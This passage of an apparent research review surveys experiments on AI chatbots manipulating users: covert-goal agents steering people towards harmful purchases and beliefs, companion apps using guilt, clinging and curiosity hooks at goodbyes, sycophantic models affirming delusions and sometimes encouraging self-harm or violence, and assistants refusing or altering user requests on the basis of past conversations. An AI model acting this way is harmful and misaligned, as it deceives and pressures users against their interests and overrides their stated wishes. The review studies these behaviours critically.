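The averages also reveal little about unusually vulnerable people. If a feed exploited only a small minority, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did, most participants in an experiment would be unaffected, and the average could look reassuringly close to zero.

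## What chatbot experiments show about belief, decisions and leaving

Researchers can change which posts people see in a feed, but they can't easily give the feed a secret goal, as they can with a chatbot. They write the goal into the chatbot's standing instructions, hide it from the participant, and compare what the participant believes or chooses before and after the conversation. Four projects, with nearly 15,000 participants in total, have tested either hidden goals of this kind or the tactics that companion apps use when someone tries to leave. Chatbots with a hidden goal usually moved people towards it, though often not far. Telling the chatbots to use manipulative tactics as well made surprisingly little difference.

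### Choosing against one's own interests

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make three decisions each, either about shopping (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop) or about emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Each scenario described a user's situation and offered four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful shopping options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the user's budget, and a cheap one whose subscription fees would exceed the budget later. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

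Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three agents. The neutral agent had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option. Its imaginary score was 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

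| Agent | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the good option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These effects are large, but a move from one harmful option to another also counts as harmful, so 61.4% is not the share of people who gave up a good choice. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the neutral agent), but the table's figures match the reported effect sizes.

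Sabour and colleagues argue that people are easier to manipulate about money, perhaps because they see software as objective about prices and features. The table only weakly supports this, because people made more harmful moves in the purchase scenarios even with the neutral agent. The hidden goal added nearly as much for emotional problems (about 30 percentage points) as for purchases (about 33).

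Most participants thought the manipulative agents were helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% said this about the agent with only a hidden goal, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In their written impressions, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, rising to 28.9% when the agent also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not significantly different from the 2.5% who suspected the neutral agent. The influence seems to have been mostly covert, but nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected anything, and some may have had doubts they didn't write down.

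The set-up probably made steering easier than it would usually be. The products had no names or brands, so participants had little information beyond a short description and the agent's advice. They were also choosing for an imaginary user and lost nothing if they chose badly.

### Small shifts in belief

In the experiment reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 participants from the US and UK each chose a question that people might really ask a chatbot, about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

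About two-thirds of them talked to a version with a hidden incentive. Harmful incentives included making the user depend on the chatbot, collecting unnecessary personal details and promoting sponsored products. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging the user to find support offline or pointing out cheaper alternatives. The researchers measured *belief shift*, the second rating minus the first, and counted shifts in the direction of the incentive as positive.

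Beliefs shifted by an average of 5.83 points with a hidden incentive and 1.44 without one (d = 0.20). The medians were only 2 points and zero, respectively, so many people's beliefs hardly changed. Of the two kinds of incentive, harmful ones shifted beliefs by about 10 points, while prosocial ones had no detectable effect.

The overall average of 5.83 points is also hard to reconcile with the group averages. The four groups with a hidden incentive were of similar size and averaged 9.70, 10.38, −2.77 and −0.36, which gives an overall average of about 4.2. If 4.2 is right, the effect size falls to about 0.13, and the difference from the control groups may not be statistically significant. The contrast between harmful and prosocial incentives doesn't depend on this figure and is much stronger evidence.

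The researchers suggest that many people already agreed with the prosocial positions, which left little room to move them further. Someone who already thinks that rest matters can't become much more convinced of it, but may still be open to the idea that successful people work through the weekend. The result therefore doesn't show that chatbots are better at doing harm than good, but it does suggest that a chatbot with a hidden commercial or engagement goal has more room to change minds than one with a benevolent goal.

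The conversations without an incentive are reassuring about ordinary use. The average shift was indistinguishable from zero in one of the two control groups. In the other, it was 3.45 points, which was statistically significant on one test and just short of significance on another.

#### Predicting the shift

Predicting which conversations change minds could help a company steer people, or catch a chatbot that was steering them. The same researchers gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual shifts had correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect.

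The models predicted belief changes better than chance, but not accurately enough to be very useful for any one person. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error of about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting that nobody would change their mind. According to the abstract, models underestimate belief shifts, but the detailed results are mixed. The average real shift was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores noticeably helped only one of the four models. Existing methods for spotting manipulative language did worse, and none of those tested correlated well with real changes in belief.

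### Decisions with money attached

A person can move an opinion slider by ten points without being willing to act on the change. Akbulut and colleagues therefore asked participants to act on their views, in some cases with money they believed was their own. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

One group talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another talked to a model that had the covert goal but no prescribed tactics, and was instructed not to deceive. The control group read flip cards with arguments that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a final opinion and faced two further decisions, one a commitment in principle and one involving money.

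In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus ($3 in the US). In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further bonus of about a dollar on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, then decided whether to consult a health adviser and whether to give up some of their bonus for a trial of several days. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

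| Domain | Strengthened a view | Reversed a view | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, the manipulative one by more | Both models beat the cards | No significant difference | Both models beat the cards |
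| Health | The model with only a goal did worse than the cards | Only the manipulative model beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The finance result is the most worrying, because people staked money on a strategy that a model with a covert goal had helped to shape. But even this result comes from comparing a conversation with a set of cards. People in a conversation can ask about whatever they don't understand, so an honest adviser might have outperformed the cards too. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds in response to good arguments.

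The health result may have more to do with the cards than with the model. The researchers presented the health cards as focus-group reviews, which were unusually convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, possibly because of its built-in safety rules.

Results from one country did not carry over well to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, they were more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice, even though their existing views strengthened less. Measuring only beliefs would have understated how easily they were influenced.

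### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

Guilt trips, scare stories and false deadlines may be a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one such cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the model given only a covert goal, yet the two models changed people's views about equally often. Sabour and colleagues similarly found that giving a chatbot a list of psychological tactics did not increase the share of harmful choices.

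Sabour and colleagues gave their simpler agent a hidden objective, but they also instructed it to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider the weaknesses that went with the user's personality. Their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm therefore goes slightly too far, although the agent may have devised many of the tactics itself.

In the policy studies, people were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it cast doubt on the world around them or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or a model may use them when it is already failing to persuade.

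In Sabour's experiment, the agent with the list of tactics mostly chose pleasant ones. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%. This may help explain why so few people suspected the agent in those scenarios.

Information appears to persuade people more than pressure does in political conversations with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model further for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both worked largely by getting the model to produce more relevant information quickly.

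The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. A participant sees a calm series of apparent facts, which might seem like rational persuasion, and has no obvious reason to feel manipulated. But some of these conversations would count as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which includes misrepresenting information.

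These experiments provide less evidence about covert *emotional* steering than some of their titles suggest. The "emotional" decisions in Sabour's study were decisions about emotional subjects, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* measured beliefs. None of the experiments on hidden goals tracked participants' moods during the conversation, so they can't show whether changes in mood led participants to change their minds.

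### What personalisation means

The evidence conflicts on whether an AI system becomes much more persuasive once it knows whom it is talking to, partly because researchers use "personalisation" for different things. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that this knowledge makes a large difference.

According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, Matz and colleagues (2024) personalised messages by having a generative model write them to suit the reader's psychological profile. These messages were significantly more persuasive than generic ones from the same kind of model. They were short advertisements about products, health and politics, and the reader could not reply.

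In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, personalisation meant giving the chatbot the participant's answers to a questionnaire about demographics, values and personality. With harmful incentives, the average shift was 10.38 points with this profile and 9.70 without it, a difference that was not significant. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, personalisation meant tailoring the model's arguments to information about the participant, and it mattered less than training or instructions.

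These findings can be reconciled. The writer of an advertisement gets one attempt and can't see the reader's reaction, so a profile is the only way to adapt the message. A chatbot can adapt to what people type. If someone asks whether to leave a job and mentions a new baby, the model can respond to that without a personality score, and even the "generic" version in these experiments did this. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether a profile has any further effect in a conversation that already adapts to the person.

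The null result in *The Hidden Puppet Master* is also fairly imprecise. Its figures are compatible with a gain of about five points from the profile, which would be half as large again as the effect without it. The political experiments are much larger, so they are better evidence that the gain is usually small, at least in politics.

Neither study tested the kind of knowledge that a platform builds up over years. A long history might reveal that someone makes impulsive purchases after arguments with a sister, whereas a questionnaire records only general traits such as conscientiousness or anxiety. The phone-log study by Ahmed and colleagues found that a person's own past was far more informative than general patterns, so it is too early to conclude that personal data gives a persuader little advantage. Sabour's experiment can't show how much advantage it gives, because all three agents knew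 the participant's personality.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character, provide the best evidence about deployed products. A user's farewell allows such a system to detect the moment it is about to lose that user's attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did.

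The researchers then audited six popular apps. They ran 200 conversations on each app, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
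| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressing them to stay.

The average falls to about 25% without the replies that only suggested the user was leaving too soon, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say innocently. These made up about a third of the manipulative replies. The rest included replies that are much harder to defend, in which the companion claimed to need the user, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back.

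The audit also doesn't show where the behaviour came from. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and on some platforms users write the characters. A possessive reply might come from a character's description, the model's training or an instruction by the company. The pressure on the user is the same in each case, but who is responsible and how to stop it depend on the source.

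#### What the hooks do

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

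| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every hook kept people longer than the neutral reply. The most effective one produced between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra time. De Freitas and colleagues describe the gain as up to 14 times, a ratio that is large because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no messages.

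Part of the gain may come from politeness. The neutral reply ended the conversation by wishing the user a peaceful day, while each hook called for an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow, might also have kept people for a few more messages. The experiment didn't include such a question, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving a conversation unfinished.

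The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 42.8% included a polite reply. One participant reassured a pleading Jessie that it had been "more than enough". An app that measures engagement by counting messages would record all these messages as success, including those from people trying to leave.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Their ratings suggested that curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" hook, and that anger explained some of the extra messages after all five hooks. But anger did not make people stay longer, which fits the short, irritated replies many of them sent. When Jessie grabbed the user's arm, about a third of those who wrote back objected, and one asked whether it was a threat. Guilt had no measurable role, though people may feel little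 guilt about leaving a companion they met 15 minutes earlier.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the curiosity hook after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both. People who received the hook were more curious than those who received a neutral reply, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more.

The risk to the company depends heavily on the tactic. Clinging and grabbing made people much more likely to say that they would leave the app, criticise it to others or support a lawsuit. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these measures, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all five tactics, or a training process that selected for engagement, would therefore tend to keep the hook that users object to least. De Freitas (2026), in a webinar also called *Emotional Manipulation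 by AI Companions*, says that people who perceive a manipulative intention become less likely to stay out of curiosity. This suggests that the hook works partly because it is covert.

### Warm chatbots and sad users

A companion chatbot can mislead someone without having a hidden goal. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner makes a model less truthful. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

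Warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four kinds of question, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a mistaken belief, the gap was 11 points. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

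To test whether any extra training might damage a model, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models did about as well as the original models and sometimes better. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Warm replies were shorter on average, but this explained very little of the difference.

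An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that simply telling a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated mistaken beliefs, such instructions raised the error rate by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12 in another.

These tests examined what warm models write and involved no users, so they don't show what people believe afterwards. They also don't show that kindness and accuracy are incompatible. The warm training examples contained validating language as well as friendly phrasing, and a developer could presumably train a model on gentle replies that still corrected the user. But a chatbot designed to become warmer whenever it detects sadness could become least reliable when a sad user is deciding whether to stop taking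 a medicine.

### Outside the laboratory

These experiments could overstate or understate the effects chatbots have in daily life. Several features of the studies probably exaggerate the effects. Participants were paid, and those in Sabour's study could earn a bonus partly for the quality of their dialogue, so they may have listened to a chatbot more patiently than people usually would. In the experiments on hidden goals, they also had to keep talking for a minimum number of turns, when in ordinary life they might have ignored the first reply. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look up a claim or discover that a charity didn't exist.

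Other features of the experiments probably make the measured effects too small. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided subjects such as self-harm and serious coercion. These sensible precautions leave out the people and situations that cause most concern. The next section covers research on loneliness and delusion, which comes closer to them. The experiments also tested people who had no history with the chatbot, whereas someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year may find its requests harder to refuse.

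Another reason for uncertainty is that most of these experiments used GPT-4o or models of a similar age, which are now well behind the best available. Newer models may be better at both steering people and refusing to do so. Hackenburg's results suggest that how a developer trains and instructs a model will matter more than its size.

The largest gap in this evidence is that researchers supplied the chatbots' goals in the experiments on beliefs and choices. The results show what an operator could achieve by doing the same, but they don't show that any popular assistant has a hidden sales target or political aim. Training on user feedback could produce a similar tendency without anyone specifying it, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, but these experiments did not test for that. Only the audit of companion apps examined existing products, and it found pressure on users to stay rather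 than to buy or believe something.

Most of the experiments also ended after a single session. A belief that changes during a chat may change back within days, but the effect can also last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again about a month later and found that a substantial part of the persuasive effect remained. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also cites work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Repeating a tactic could weaken or strengthen it. If an AI companion tells a user every night that it has one more thing to say, the user may learn that it is never worth hearing, or may get into the habit of staying up for it.

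## Whether adaptive content isolates people from other information

Adaptive content systems could cause *informational isolation*, a narrowing of the sources, views and people from which someone learns about the world. A feed could narrow to a few topics or opinions. A generator could make content for a single viewer, so that nobody else can check it. A chatbot could agree with someone so consistently that they stop hearing objections, and time spent with any of these systems could replace time spent with people. Researchers have most often tested whether feeds narrow in this way, and they have found little support for the popular idea that feeds seal people inside a bubble.

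### Measuring how narrow a feed is

A common measure of narrowing is Shannon entropy, which captures how evenly a feed spreads its items over a set of topics:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one topic's share of the feed, and the sum runs over all topics. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to work out the topic of the next item.

A feed split equally among eight topics has an entropy of 3 bits. If it changes to show one topic 75% of the time and splits the rest equally among the other seven, the main topic contributes 0.31 bits and the other seven together contribute 1.20, for a total of about 1.5. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.9, which means the feed is only about as varied as one split equally among three topics, even though it still covers eight.

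The measured variety of a feed depends on how researchers define topics. Splitting "sport" into football, tennis and cycling makes the same feed look more varied. Researchers also need to compare the feed with what people read elsewhere, since a keen gardener might read just as narrowly in a library.

A bigger limitation is that topic entropy doesn't measure viewpoint, truth or mood. A feed split evenly among eight topics could score 3 bits even if every item came from supporters of one party, while a feed only about immigration would score zero even if it included every serious position on the subject. The late-night viewer might see a varied set of clips about burglary, tap water, plane crashes and a new virus, and find every one of them alarming. Researchers can calculate entropy over sources or political leanings instead, but someone has to label the leanings, and false claims still add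 to the variety.

### The filter bubble

Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He asked two friends to search Google for "BP" around the company's 2010 oil spill, and one got investment information while the other got news. The strong form of the claim is that personalisation shows people only what they already like and agree with, and that they can't tell what is missing.

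Facebook users in the US still see content from the other political side. The control group in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment got about a fifth of its content from that side. Only about one US user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, tried to separate the effect of ranking from that of users' choices. They studied 10.1 million US users who had stated their politics on their profiles, and measured the share of news from the opposing political side among the stories these users could have seen, those they saw and those they clicked.

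| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| News from the other side if people saw a random selection | 45% | 40% |
| News from the other side among what friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Further relative reduction from ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further relative reduction from choosing what to click | 6% | 17% |

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than ranking did. The table supports this directly for conservatives. For liberals, ranking reduced exposure slightly more than their choices about what to click, so the conclusion holds only if having like-minded friends also counts as a choice. The effects of ranking and clicking are also hard to separate, because people click more on whatever the ranking puts at the top.

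Research on search engines supports the same conclusion. Robertson and colleagues recorded what people saw and clicked during two US election seasons, and summed up the result in their title, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (2023). Building a feed from what people say they want doesn't necessarily expose them to more opposing views. The feed that Milli and colleagues built this way showed fewer posts from political opponents.

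These studies are good evidence against the strong claim, but they may overestimate how much users' own choices narrow what they see. Algorithms lead people to follow some accounts, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, and a study that began afterwards would count those follows as the users' own choices.

Seeing posts from political opponents doesn't necessarily teach people what those opponents think. Twitter's engagement ranking favoured posts that were hostile to political opponents, and someone who sees the other party mainly through its angriest members may understand it less well than someone who rarely encounters it. Most of this research concerns partisan news in the United States. It can't rule out a severe narrowing of what a small number of people see, or narrowing on subjects such as dieting, where the harm has little to do with party politics.

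### Content that nobody else sees

Entropy measures the variety within a single feed, so it doesn't detect a loss of overlap between feeds. Two neighbours' feeds could each score 3 bits without sharing a single item. If one neighbour mentions an alarming clip from their feed, the other can't reply that they saw it too and that it turned out to be wrong.

Broadcasters and newspapers showed the same content to many people, which provided an unplanned check on misleading content. A misleading television advertisement reached rival firms, reporters and people who already owned the product, as well as the people it might fool. Any of them could object, and everyone else knew which advertisement they meant. This check could work even if the people being misled noticed nothing, but it was slow and failed whenever most of the audience shared the same mistake.

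Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, argues that personalised chatbots remove this protection, because only one person sees each message and watchdogs can't track it. In one invented example, a nurse has told an employer's AI platform about burnout, poor sleep and money worries after a divorce. The hospital then offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and the nurse asks the chatbot whether to take them. The chatbot has the information to choose the argument most likely to work. A colleague who asked the same question might get a different argument, and neither would find out unless they compared screens. The article is an opinion piece, and Lachman doesn't report an employer doing this.

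The company usually keeps a log of such messages, and users can often save their own, so Lachman overstates the case in writing that the messages leave no trace. But there is no public record, and there are no bystanders who might object. A log that only one person and one company can read will usually come to light only if the person already suspects something or an outsider obtains access, which the next section discusses.

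Users can recognise a problem more easily when they all experience it. Everyone who used OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was talking to the same overeager model, so users could recognise one another's complaints, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The simulated chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained was harder to catch because it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. If such a product existed, the other 98% could truthfully tell a worried relative that it had always given them sensible advice.

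Video is not yet tailored to individual viewers. Kuaishou shows each generated advertisement to anyone with the same predicted interests, so each one still has an audience, although its members don't know who the others are. Each chatbot conversation, however, is already unique, and the user's own words help determine the replies.

### One-sided questions

People often search in a way that favours what they already believe. Someone who suspects that coffee is unhealthy may type "caffeine risks" and get results that answer the query but give a one-sided picture of coffee. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this behaviour with nearly 10,000 participants, using Google, ChatGPT, an AI version of Bing and the researchers' own tools. People's prior beliefs influenced their search terms, and the narrow results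 that followed limited how much they changed their minds.

The researchers then altered the tools to give broader answers to the same narrow questions. People updated their beliefs more and found the broader answers about as useful as the narrow ones, so a fairly simple change can reduce this kind of isolation. A system can produce it just by answering exactly the question it receives, without profiling users or trying to please them.

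Conversation may make the problem worse. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with search through a chatbot built on a language model. People who used the chatbot asked more questions that leaned towards their existing view. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot opinions, and the bias increased further when it shared the user's. A chatbot returns a single answer and encourages follow-up questions along the same line, without the unwanted headlines that some readers would see in a list of web results.

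These are short experiments on people with an ordinary interest in the subject. They show that a conversation can bias what someone looks for, but not that people remain isolated afterwards, when they can open another tab or ask a friend.

### When a chatbot keeps agreeing

Some people have stopped checking their chatbot's claims against anything else. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, including one who died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and when the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. About half the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed at length whether AI was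 sentient.

The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to be sentient or dismissing contrary evidence, and had a language model apply them to every message. On a sample, its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement 77.9% of the time. The match was much worse for some codes, so the smaller percentages are only rough.

The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with some mark of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and told one person that an idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. In 21.2% of messages, they implied that they had feelings or were conscious. Someone who discussed their ideas mainly with such a chatbot would have heard very little disagreement.

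After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking. It is at least as plausible that people who were already absorbed both said romantic things and kept writing, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

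In 69 of the logged messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged violence in 33.3% of cases according to the paper's figures, but 17% according to its text. The lower number may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the rate at which the chatbots *discouraged* violence, 16.7%.

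These percentages don't apply to ordinary users, because many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that agreement caused the delusions, or even that these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual. Some participants might have become ill without a chatbot, perhaps more slowly or with different delusions. The logs are more useful as a record of what happened. One person began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters, a belief that a friend reading the conversation would probably have questioned.

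*DelusionEval* (2026) reconstructed 589 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and tested how newer chatbots would continue them. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with the spirals. Reusing real histories makes this a harder test than asking a single alarming question, because the model starts with a long record of agreeing with the user. But no user replies to the new model, so the test can't show how a real person would respond.

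A chatbot with a long memory can also make it harder for someone to change course. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected reports of assistants that used earlier conversations as grounds for questioning or altering a new request. One assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. In an experiment with 360 participants, some received an AI-written letter that suspended an arrangement instead of cancelling it. Three-quarters of them sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted the request, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. These assistants gave too much weight to a person's past views, much as a sycophantic chatbot gives too much weight to their current ones. Both repeat the person's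 own views to them, and the person may mistake this for independent advice.

### Time with a chatbot and time with people

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be avoiding people or may have nobody to talk to. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab investigated this in 2025 with a randomised trial and a study of real use.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

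The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use. People who were becoming lonelier during those four weeks might have turned to the chatbot more, which would produce the same result as the chatbot making them lonely. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

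*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable account of voice in the same trial. Among people who used the chatbot for similar lengths of time, voice was associated with better wellbeing. However, a pleasant voice could itself lead people to talk for longer, so adjusting for usage time loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

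Their study of real use had no random assignment. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, so no employee had to read them. The team also analysed 4,076 survey responses and compared randomly chosen users of the voice feature with people who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Heavy use was correlated with signs of emotional dependence and less perceived contact with people.

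Only a minority of either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the people most relevant to this question, because it appeared on ChatGPT's website while the voice feature was at first available only on phones. Emotional use was concentrated among a few people, so the trial's average over 981 people could look normal even if a handful were withdrawing from everyone they knew.

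#### A trial of friendlier and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether a chatbot's manner affects people's social lives. The researchers asked 2,026 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. They randomly assigned participants to one of these versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats.

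People felt better immediately after talking to the relationship-seeking versions than to the colder ones, though the difference shrank over the month. They also reported being sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, each by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. People became more attached to moderately warm versions than to the most intense ones.

None of this had a discernible effect on *social health*, the researchers' combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The estimated difference was 0.05 standard deviations in favour of the relationship-seeking versions (range −0.04 to 0.13). This is fairly strong evidence that using a friendlier chatbot for a few minutes a day doesn't noticeably isolate most people within a month, but it is weak evidence about people who use one for four hours a night.

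After a month, participants assigned to talk to the AI about emotional problems had slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics (0.09 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues then compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional health was better after a month of political conversations and no different after a month of emotional ones. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time without doing direct harm. This explanation is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

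About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less over the month while growing sadder about parting from it, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. I expect some people to fit this pattern by chance, since everyone's ratings go up and down. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 20 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern.

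#### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

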